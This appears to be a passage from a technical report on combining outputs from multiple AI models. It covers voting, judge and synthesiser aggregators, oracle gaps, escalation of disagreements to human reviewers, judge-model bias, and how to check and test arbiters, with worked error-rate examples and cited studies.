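On FRAMES, giving the aggregator the documents along with the candidates' answers recovered all of the lost accuracy. On MultiHopRAG, a test based on news articles, the aggregator was still ten points less accurate than with the documents alone, so the candidates' answers reduced accuracy even when the evidence was available. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model graded the answers. In a sample of 60 answers that people checked, this model had rejected ten of the 26 correct ones, mostly because they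 were worded differently.

Blending incompatible claims can be almost unavoidable when different models supply different parts of an answer. Suppose three candidates are standing in an election, and a system takes each candidate's chances from a different model. The models might give 50%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120% even though each number may be part of a sensible forecast. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) built forecasts in this way for prediction market questions on which exactly one outcome could occur. With models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the 268 combined forecasts were inconsistent. That percentage counts even tiny inconsistencies, and the average inconsistency was 39% smaller than with less capable models. Making the probabilities consistent improved the forecasts slightly.

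Text is harder to correct because its parts don't have to add up to a fixed total. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* warns that claims which seem compatible may refer to different periods, populations or definitions, as in the example of the town and the district. The system it describes therefore has an intermediate stage that lists the agreements and conflicts between the candidate answers before the synthesiser writes. Microsoft's Model Council lets readers check the original reports for disagreements that the summary has obscured.

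A synthesiser that writes a new answer can also be right when every candidate is wrong. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) gives an example from MATH-500. All the attempts by Gemma 3 4B, a small model, contained calculation errors. The same model then read the attempts, without seeing the original question, and wrote a correct solution. The paper reports too few such cases to show that developers can rely on this.

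### Correct answers that aggregators lose

Researchers often compare an aggregator with an "oracle", an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any candidate has given one. The difference between their results shows how many correct answers the aggregator loses. The table includes results from *RE-PRESENT* and from the main system that Kankariya and Arık tested.

| Aggregator | Test | At least one candidate right | Aggregator right | Available correct answers lost |
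|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, models with 7–9 billion parameters | Seven multiple-choice benchmarks | 92.9% | 80.3% | 14% |
| Pooling, models with 14–32 billion parameters | Seven multiple-choice benchmarks | 95.4% | 86.7% | 9% |
| PoTRE with Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0% | 39.8% | 17% |
| PoTRE with Gemini 3 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 50.8% | 44.0% | 13% |
| PoTRE with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.0% | 49.9% | 11% |

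PoTRE runs one model in four different ways. One agent writes a solution and revises it in response to a critic, another plans before it answers, a third picks the best of eight attempts, and the last reasons step by step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a final call to the model selects one of the four answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four agents answered 1,210 questions correctly and the whole system answered 1,248, while a perfect selector would have reached 1,399. The selector therefore achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement. Kankariya and Arık found that removing some of the agents could cut token use by up to 85% and still raise accuracy, because the extra candidates had made the final step less accurate.

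The oracle's lead overstates what a better aggregator could achieve, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If three models answer yes/no questions at random, at least one is right 87.5% of the time, but no selector can do better than 50%. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that chance variation explained much of the apparent gap between similar models, and that none of the selection rules it tested was clearly better than using a single model.

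More attempts raise the oracle's score even if they all come from the same model. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a test of mathematical programming, an oracle choosing among eleven models scored 11 percentage points higher than the best model. On a subset of the tasks, an oracle choosing among five attempts by one mid-range model scored 10 points higher than a single attempt. Choosing the right attempt is relatively easy in programming, because tests can sometimes identify it.

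Even a perfect selector has limits. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) gives a simple bound for two models with average accuracy m and a difference in accuracy of d:

Largest possible gain over the better model = min(m, 1 − m) − d/2

For any number of models, Chen gives the largest possible gain over the best model as the share of questions the best model gets wrong, minus the share every model gets wrong. Merging two models that are right 80% and 70% of the time can therefore add up to 20 points. With models that are right 90% and 60% of the time, the average is the same but the largest possible gain is only 10 points.

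Chen also tested how much of this gain a router could achieve by choosing a model from the question alone. With 15 models, one trained router was right on 90.6% of questions and the best single model on 90.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other routers, both more sophisticated, did worse than the best model. GPT-5 mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best overall model. The questions apparently contained few clues about which model would be right.

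### Adding an unreliable member

If three models each fail independently on 10% of questions, a majority vote fails on 2.8%. If an update then makes one model wrong every time, the vote fails whenever either of the other two does, which happens on 19% of questions. That is almost twice the failure rate of one good model.

Models that are merely weaker than the others also make the merged answer worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about business ventures with what later happened to them. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.69 for the average of the three best models. Groups that included weaker models did progressively worse, and no group of three or more beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. One pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, but this small improvement could be due to chance.

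An aggregator can learn which members to trust. Ebrahimi and colleagues give each agent a credibility score and update it after every question:

New score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward is positive if the team's answer was good and negative if it was bad, and the contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer. The aggregator then gives more weight to agents with high scores. The researchers tested this with teams of five small models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On GSM8K, adding the scores to the same coordinator raised one team's accuracy from 65% to 75.5% and another's from 23% to 42%.

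These gains are useful because a majority vote would normally fail when most of the members are unreliable. But the method needs feedback on whether each answer was good, which another model, GPT-4o mini, provided in these experiments. If that model rewards bad answers, the system learns to trust the wrong agents. When a language model acts as coordinator, the method also assumes that the coordinator is trustworthy, so the scores protect the system from faulty agents but not from a faulty coordinator.

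### When merging can add something

If all the channels are copies of one model, it isn't obvious that merging their answers can produce anything new. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study this mathematically. They assume that each copy gives the output that best fits its prompt, within the limits of what the model can do, and that prompts can describe only broad features of the desired output. They prove that merging gives a developer access to new outputs only if it does at least one of three things, which a reading list can illustrate:

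- **Feasibility expansion** produces something that no single copy could. If every copy invents some references, but each invents different ones, keeping only those that appear on two lists removes the inventions.
- **Support expansion** covers more than any one of the inputs. If one copy lists theoretical papers and another lists experiments, the combined list includes both.
- **Binding set contraction** turns outputs at the limits of the model's range into one inside it. If the model can only be made to favour theory or experiments as strongly as it is able to, combining one list of each kind gives a better balance.

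Doing one of these things is necessary for a benefit but does not guarantee one. A selector that only returns one copy's output does none of them, because the developer could have obtained that output with a single prompt. But the theory leaves out random errors, which voting is mainly meant to reduce.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* approaches the question through information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the agents produce M from C alone:

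I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the original material does, so an ideal model that reads all of that material will do at least as well as an ideal aggregator that reads only the messages. Kim's results on MultiHopRAG, where the aggregator did best with the documents alone, fit this argument.

Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can overlook facts in long or confusing material, so agents that each handle part of it may recover more than a single model would. The argument also assumes that only C connects the messages with the answer. But a second model may have learned a relevant fact in training that the first did not, and its message can then add information.

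### One model with the same computing budget

Running several models usually takes more computation than running one, so an improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from merging the answers. To separate the two, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same total number of "thinking" tokens, which models use to reason before they answer. One of the designs was an ensemble, which split the tokens equally among several workers and had a judge pick the best answer.

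With a budget of 500 tokens, the single model answered 39% of questions correctly, averaged over four models and two tests that require combining several facts. The best multi-agent design, a debate, reached 38%, and the ensemble with a judge reached about 31%, probably because each worker had only a fraction of the budget. With 100 tokens, the debate beat the single model 37% to 29%, but neither had room for much reasoning. At larger budgets, the single model was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

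The comparison was less equal for the Gemini models, because a single call often stopped well short of its budget while several calls together produced more visible reasoning. For example, on FRAMES with a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% with a debate and 60% alone. Prompting the single model to consider different interpretations before answering often reduced this disadvantage.

PoTRE had more success against repeated use of the same model. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 50%, compared with 46% for a vote among 16 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the vote scored 80% and PoTRE scored 78%. Kankariya and Arık report that PoTRE used about as many tokens as the larger votes, or fewer. Its four ways of working can therefore be more useful than 16 similar attempts, but a developer has to compare them on the intended task.

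## Sending disagreements to a person

An aggregator can pass on the answer when the models agree and escalate the question to a person when they don't. Two models are enough for this, as in a self-checking pair, because the comparison only has to show that something may be wrong. The person then works out which answer is right, if either is.

### Arguing machines

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tested this idea on image recognition. They treated one neural network, ResNet-50, as the main system and used a second, VGG-16, to challenge it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the two networks' first choices differed for 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the test set. The researchers assumed that a person would label all of these images correctly, rather than recruiting reviewers.

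| System | First choice wrong | Right label not among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Both networks' outputs combined | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Person checks a random 23.3% of images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Person checks the disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Because the imagined person makes no mistakes, checking random images also reduces the error. The difference between the last two rows is therefore the benefit of using disagreement to choose which images to check. A real person who got 10% of the escalated images wrong would raise the top-five error from 2.8% to about 5.1%.

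The 10.7% of first choices that are still wrong come from images to which both networks gave the same wrong label, so no reviewer would ever see them. The 2017 version of *Arguing Machines* nevertheless stated that, with human supervision, disagreement was enough to improve accuracy "arbitrarily". The 2019 version dropped that word.

In a second experiment, the main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the challenger was a network trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving. A program added up the difference between the two systems' steering angles over one second and compared the total with a threshold. The program predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage in the next five seconds, either by itself or because the driver took over.

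That accuracy comes from a test in which half the moments were near a disengagement and half were ordinary driving. On the road, ordinary driving is far more common. The data contained about 6,500 disengagements, which at six seconds each fill only 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the program is wrong on 9.6% of moments of either kind, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms. Fridman and colleagues also demonstrated a warning display in a moving car but did not measure whether it helped drivers.

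### Fewer disagreements, more errors

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions and each is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors are independent, exactly one model is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of questions, and these go to a reviewer. Both are wrong on 0.05² = 0.25% of questions, but these don't go to the reviewer because the models agree.

If half of each model's errors come from a cause that affects both, the models are both wrong on about 2.6% of cases and disagree on only 4.9%. The table also includes a reviewer who gets 10% of the escalated cases wrong, and a third situation in which the models have improved.

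| Each model's errors | Sent to review | Silently wrong | Total wrong, including the reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 9.5% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 5%, half of them shared | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 2.5%, independent | 4.9% | 0.06% | 0.55% |

The last two rows have the same amount of review, but one has about 40 times as many silent errors. If disagreements halve after an update, the models may have become more accurate or merely more alike, and the disagreement rate cannot distinguish the two. Language models share many errors, so the second explanation is realistic.

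Checking a random sample of the agreed answers can separate the two. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, did this while transcribing French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each entry, matching fields passed automatically, and a person decided the rest. In the final dataset, 12% to 14% of fields went to a person, depending on the pair of models. Before Yi removed the columns of text that were hardest for the models, the models disagreed on 20% to 25% of fields.

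Yi's reviewers checked 60 fields on which the models had agreed and found no errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If 2.7% of agreed answers were wrong, as in the second row of the table, reviewers checking 60 would still find no errors about one time in five. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 110 checks without an error.

### Choosing what to escalate

Disagreement is only one possible signal. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) study several ways for a classifier to reject its own doubtful outputs. They aim to turn wrong answers into rejections, which the surrounding system can handle, rather than to produce more right answers. They judge a method by the share of wrong answers it rejects and the share of its rejections that were wrong answers. By these measures, disagreement with VGG-16 caught 58% of ResNet-50's wrong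 first choices, and ResNet-50 had got 62% of the escalated images wrong.

An earlier road-sign system shows how large the effect can be with weak models. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024) placed three small classifiers in a chain, each preceded by another network that estimated whether the classifier would be right. A single classifier was right on 62.5% of images and wrong on 37.5%. The chain was right on 64.1%, wrong on 7.9%, and rejected 28.0%. A version that had to answer every image was right on only 67.3%, so few of the rejections were needless. But the system still needs a way to handle the rejected images, more than a quarter of the total, for instance by slowing the car down.

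Models' stated confidence can reveal some errors even when the models agree. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several agents debate a question and give a probability for each answer. The system averages these probabilities and keeps a set of plausible answers, calibrated to contain the right one about 95% of the time. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, it defers to a person. In eight subject areas of MMLU-Pro, 81.9% of the debates that ended in a wrong consensus still had more than one plausible answer, so the system could have sent them to a person. Some areas required heavy human review, and in law most cases went to a person.

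*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the standard rule that a system should defer to a person only when the person is more likely to be right. Otherwise, adding a weak second model and a fairly good reviewer can produce more errors than using a strong model alone. Suppose model A is wrong on 1% of yes/no questions and model B on 20%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 20.6% of questions, and A is right on 96% of those. If a reviewer who is right on 90% of the disagreements decides them, the total error rate rises from A's 1% to about 2.3%.

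Experiments with language models have also had mixed results. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) passed hard questions from a small model to a large one and then to a human expert. The combined system beat single models on three question sets but not on MedQA, a medical exam.

If one kind of mistake is much less serious than the other, the system may not need a person to settle disagreements. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes this choice for literature reviews, where researchers can either send papers on which the models disagree to a person or keep every paper that either model recommends. Keeping every recommended paper loses fewer relevant ones but leaves more to read later.

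### Review load and waiting time

Suppose the two models with independent 5% error rates answer 300 questions an hour. About 28.5 disagreements go to review each hour, and at two minutes each they take one person 57 minutes. If unusual conditions double the disagreement rate, 57 cases arrive each hour and the reviewer can finish only 30. After three hours, a new case waits more than two and a half hours.

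A surge of this kind occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, some cars remained stopped at junctions, and the company suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

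Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day, though not all involved dark traffic signals. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a San Francisco supervisors' committee hearing, at least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

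The cars requested help because of uncertainty, not disagreement between two channels, but escalating disagreements to a person has the same weakness. Staffing for average demand relies on requests arriving more or less independently, and one cause can make a whole fleet request help at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often.

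Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how a system should allow for the queue. It should defer when:

Probability that the model is right < 1 − (cost of one more review / cost of a wrong answer)

Each review delays later cases, and this does more harm as the backlog grows. If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as a review when the queue is short, the system should defer any case in which its confidence is below 90%. If a long queue makes a review three times as bad as before, the system should defer only below 70%. More wrong answers therefore get through when the reviewers are busiest, and once the queue is full, the system cannot defer at all.

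Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the case. If a few lucky results make the system overconfident in a certain kind of answer, it stops deferring such answers and gets no feedback that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. Like Fridman and colleagues, they assume that the experts are always right.

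Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a human reviewer who tires. In one of their scenarios, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls towards 70%. A system that tracked the reviewer's workload did better than systems that ignored it. But the reviewers were simulated, so the result applies to real people only if they tire in a similar way.

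Some decisions cannot wait for a person. A driver may have a few seconds to respond to a steering disagreement, and in the incident near Pamplona, the technicians on the ground took about 50 minutes to suspect the frozen sensors. A system that escalates such a decision needs a safe way to hold the situation until the answer arrives.

### Reviewers who follow the machine and reviewers who overrule it

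People often accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have spotted the error, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the figures describe one demanding test rather than ordinary practice.

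Reviewers trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), doctors who had received AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time when working alone may therefore do much worse after reading a wrong answer.

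Breast screening in England provides evidence of the opposite mistake. Two people read each mammogram, and arbiters settle disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests. At some centres the arbiters also review every recall the two readers agree on. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI for about 45,600 past cases and had 22 specialists, working in pairs, arbitrate again.

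The AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) similarly found 32% less reading time and 60% more arbitrations.

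The arbiters in Warren and colleagues' study rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65.4% of all cancers, including those that appeared up to about three years later. After arbitration, 49.2% of all cancers were still flagged, almost the same as the 48.0% with two human readers. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

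Some of these decisions were reasonable. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. But for another 24, it had marked only the cancer.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs to see the separate answers and the material behind them, not only a merged answer. In the earlier town example, a reviewer who saw only the blended answer would have little reason to doubt it, but one who saw both 52,000 and 78,000 would know which figure to look up. The reviewer should also see if a model failed to respond, as on the acetone run.

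Yi's reviewers saw the original page next to both readings, with the differing characters highlighted. Yi argues that two conflicting answers are less likely to anchor a reviewer than a single suggestion, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. Highlighting cannot reveal a mistake that both models made. The accent in the name Douvillé was so faint that three of the project's four models left it out. The fourth skipped the entry, and the final reviewer accepted "Douville".

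Showing a person the disagreement may not be enough to resolve it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from several AIs relied less on the majority when the AIs disagreed, but their decisions did not necessarily become more accurate. Adding explanations may not help either. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Independent evidence is more promising. For example, Warren and colleagues' arbiters could often compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse.

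When people see the AI's opinion also matters. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial called GEMINI in which the usual readers and arbiter decided without seeing the AI's opinion, which kept their judgement independent of it. If they did not recall a woman but the AI would have, a further panel reviewed her case with the AI's marked regions in view.

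A person who spot-checks agreed answers should probably also judge each one before learning that the models agreed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people judging used-car prices found agreement between an AI's outputs reassuring, even though the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the outputs agreed.

### Whether the person becomes the single point of failure

The best argument for escalation is that a reviewer can reduce errors even while making more mistakes than the models. In the first row of the earlier table, the reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases and each model on only 5%, yet the total error falls from 5% to 1.2%. This is because the reviewer sees only the cases where the two models disagree, and since the models are equally accurate, each is right in only half of those cases. A reviewer may also have evidence that no model has, for example from phoning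 the patient.

On escalated cases the reviewer is the arbiter, and a wrong decision goes straight to the output. Reviewer errors account for 0.95 percentage points of the 1.2% failure rate, or almost 80% of failures. If the subsystems share errors, the reviewer accounts for only about 16%, because most failures never reach a person.

A third model that was wrong on 5% of the disagreements would do better than this reviewer and bring the total down to about 0.7%. Its error rate may be higher than that, since questions that divide two models are probably harder than average for a third. Still, a person is worth the cost and delay only if tests on such cases show that the person does better than the third model.

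Reviewers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. One of Yi's reviewers accidentally left an entry blank. After review, 1.8% of characters were wrong, compared with 1.4% for the better of the two models alone. The project recovered because it had a second pair of models with its own reviewer, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two results. This reduced the error to 0.1% on a single test page. The final reviewer was also one of the first two, so the final check was not fully independent.

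Even with several reviewers, one program compares the models' answers and selects which cases they review. If it wrongly treats two different answers as a match, no reviewer sees the disagreement.

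## Whether the arbiter needs oversight of its own

A second program could check how the first one matches answers, but the second program could be wrong too. The same problem arises for any arbiter, and it leads to an argument in four steps:

1. No later component masks the arbiter's errors, so they reach the output.
2. An arbiter that is itself an AI model makes errors often enough to matter.
3. Something therefore has to check the arbiter.
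4. Whatever checks the arbiter decides which outputs to let through, so it is another arbiter. It needs a checker too, and the checking never ends.

The first three steps describe many AI systems accurately. The last one is weaker, because a checker can be useful even if it is less reliable than the arbiter, and some checks don't depend on another model's judgement.

### Mistakes in the combining step

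*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) examines AI agents that support manufacturing decisions by calling software tools and combining the results. In every audited failure, the tools had returned correct values and the agent made the error while gathering or combining them. It might skip a production cycle or attach a value to the wrong one. The result can look plausible enough that a technician has no reason to question it. These agents combined different pieces of information rather than redundant answers, but the finding also applies to arbiters, because testing the parts does not test the component that combines their outputs.

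The harm an arbiter can do depends on how often it has a real choice to make. A judge that returns one candidate unchanged can do no harm when all the candidates are the same. If the models disagree on 5% of demands and the judge passes over a right answer on 10% of those, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. A synthesiser rewrites every answer, so if it introduces a mistake into 2% of them, it adds up to 2 points, even though its error rate is a fifth of the judge's. A developer can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program return unanimous answers and calling a model only for disagreements.

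### How often judge models choose wrongly

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. The most relevant benchmark for an arbiter is JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labelled for objective correctness rather than taste. The table shows six of the judges. Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, and position bias is how far the share of verdicts for one position departs from 50%.

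| Judge | Agreement with the correct label, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 12.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 19.2 points |

The best judge was wrong on about 4% of the comparisons and the worst on about 35%. If disagreements made up 5% of demands and judges decided only those, then at these error rates the best judge would add about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate and the worst about 1.8. The worst judge would therefore add more failures than a model that is wrong on 1% of demands produces in total. The newest judges in the study came out in March 2026, so current models may do better.

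Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal a position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be useless but perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the largest position biases of the 21 judges, yet their verdicts barely changed between runs. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench.

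Norman and colleagues rely most on Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance can't explain all of that drop, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when there are two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them. The JudgeBench error rates are therefore easier to interpret for an arbiter that has to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

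Stronger judges are less biased, but they are still biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts by a very small Qwen model and 12% to 15% of verdicts by several MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding to an answer had an effect of about 55% for the small model and 13% for the MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict. The two results are compatible, since length may have little effect on verdicts about ordinary answers even if adding padding changes them.

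Small judge models can also give different verdicts on the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated identical comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks and found that verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average. The study covered only GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so it is weak evidence about current leading models.

The best evidence on those models' consistency comes from a test of answering rather than judging. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right on repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%.

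The researchers kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five models had failed, so these success rates are probably lower than they would be on easy questions in everyday use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters most for a judge that has to read images. The result is a reason to repeat and reword test cases for any judge, because a single attempt at each can miss occasional failures.

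### Why the checking can end

When an unchecked arbiter makes a mistake, the system fails. If a checker can only block the arbiter's outputs, a wrong output requires both that the arbiter make a mistake and that the checker miss it, as with Mobileye's guardian.

Suppose an arbiter is wrong on 1% of demands, and each checker independently catches 90% of the wrong outputs but also blocks 2% of the right ones.

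| Number of checkers | Wrong outputs that get through | Right outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| One | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Two | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Three | 0.001% | 5.8% |

Some wrong outputs remain in every row, but the designer doesn't have to eliminate them all. If one wrong output in 1,000 is acceptable, the designer can stop after one checker, even though nothing checks that checker.

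The benefit of adding checkers depends on their missing different mistakes. If the arbiter gets 1% of outputs wrong and 5% of those errors look right to every checker, at least 0.05% of outputs will be wrong however many checkers the designer adds. Language-model checkers often miss the same mistakes. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible multi-agent systems, warns that judge agents can reinforce errors for this reason. *TrinityGuard* (2026) describes a safety system in which a language-model judge coordinates the agents that monitor other agents, so its alerts still depend on a model's judgement.

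A jury of identical judges has the same problem. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a standard model of correlated votes gives only 81.6%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used this kind of model to predict the accuracy of real juries. Its predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine points for predictions that assumed independence.

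The argument is therefore right about a chain of similar models. There are three ways to end the chain with something else.

Oversight of the arbiter can end at a component simple enough to verify. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, applied this idea to a flight-control computer. They rejected a single shared voter and gave each processor its own. They also left out any feature for removing faulty processors in flight. Such a feature protects against further breakdowns, but they expected the added complexity to cause more design mistakes. Their proofs still relied on a short list of assumptions that engineers can examine, for instance that electrically isolated processors fail independently.

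A safe default can also end the chain of oversight. If the checker rejects an output or doesn't respond in time, the system withholds the output, so a broken checker causes delay rather than harm. This works for an agent that pays invoices, but not where withholding an answer is dangerous.

The third way is evidence from outside the system. A supplier complains about a missing payment, a program fails a hidden test, or a patient's later scan shows a tumour. No model has to judge whether these things happened. But some mistakes never produce such evidence, and it often arrives after the harm. It is more useful for measuring an arbiter's error rate than for stopping a particular error.

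### The price of a checker

A checker can do more harm than good when the arbiter is already reliable. If the arbiter in the table were wrong on only 0.1% of demands, one checker would block about 22 correct outputs for each wrong one it caught. The checker would then be worthwhile only if letting a wrong output through were more than about 22 times as bad as blocking a correct one.

Checking also takes time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, recommends monitoring agents while they run, because they make plans as they go and developers cannot verify those plans in advance. Only one of the monitoring systems it covers had measured its overhead, and that system took milliseconds to check each rule.

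A checker can also introduce faults. In Taipei, the monitor units were meant to catch errors in the command units, but the comparison between the two shut down three working computers.

### Testing an arbiter with planted faults

A developer can test an arbiter without running the channels, by giving it recorded or invented answers and seeing what it does with them. The table lists some useful cases.

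| What the arbiter receives | What it should do | Fault the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A right majority and a wrong minority | Return the majority's answer | Overruling good majorities |
| A wrong majority and a right minority, with documents to consult | Return the minority's answer | Following the majority |
| Only wrong answers | Decline or escalate | Being forced to choose |
| Right answers in different words | Treat them as agreeing | Poor matching |
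| The same answers in another order | Make the same choice | Position bias |
| One answer repeated three times | Give it no extra weight | Mistaking repetition for evidence |
| Answers from all channels but one | Follow a fallback that the designer chose | An untested fallback rule |

The developer should score each case separately. On school mathematics, Yang and colleagues' ordinary judge kept most correct majority answers but found few correct minority ones. An average would have hidden this difference. The last row matters because the only failure under voting in the chemical-lookup study occurred when one model's call was lost.

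Other faults appear only when the whole system is running. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that introduces faults, such as delays, into model calls or messages between agents. The tool records each fault in the same log as normal operation, so a developer can trace the consequences step by step.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes the marks of planted faults from the record and tests whether a diagnostic method can still find what went wrong and where. This is a good test of the record itself, because if nobody can locate a planted fault, the record is unlikely to be enough to locate a real one.

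Diagnosis is much easier if the system stores every channel's original answer as well as the merged one. One reason, as *Lost in Communication* explains, is that signs of doubt can fade when one agent relays another's reply, and whoever receives the merged answer cannot recover them. Stored answers also let the developer replay old disagreements through a new arbiter without running the channels again.

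They also show when the arbiter overrode the majority. Suppose a judge did so 200 times in 10,000 demands, and later checks show that the judge was right and the majority wrong in 110 cases, the reverse in 60, and both were wrong in 30. Replacing a majority vote with this judge prevented a net 50 failures, or 0.5% of demands. If the majority had been right in 110 cases and the judge in 60, the developer should go back to the vote. Even Butler and colleagues, whose computer made no use of the voter's error reports in flight, suggested storing them for maintenance staff on the ground.

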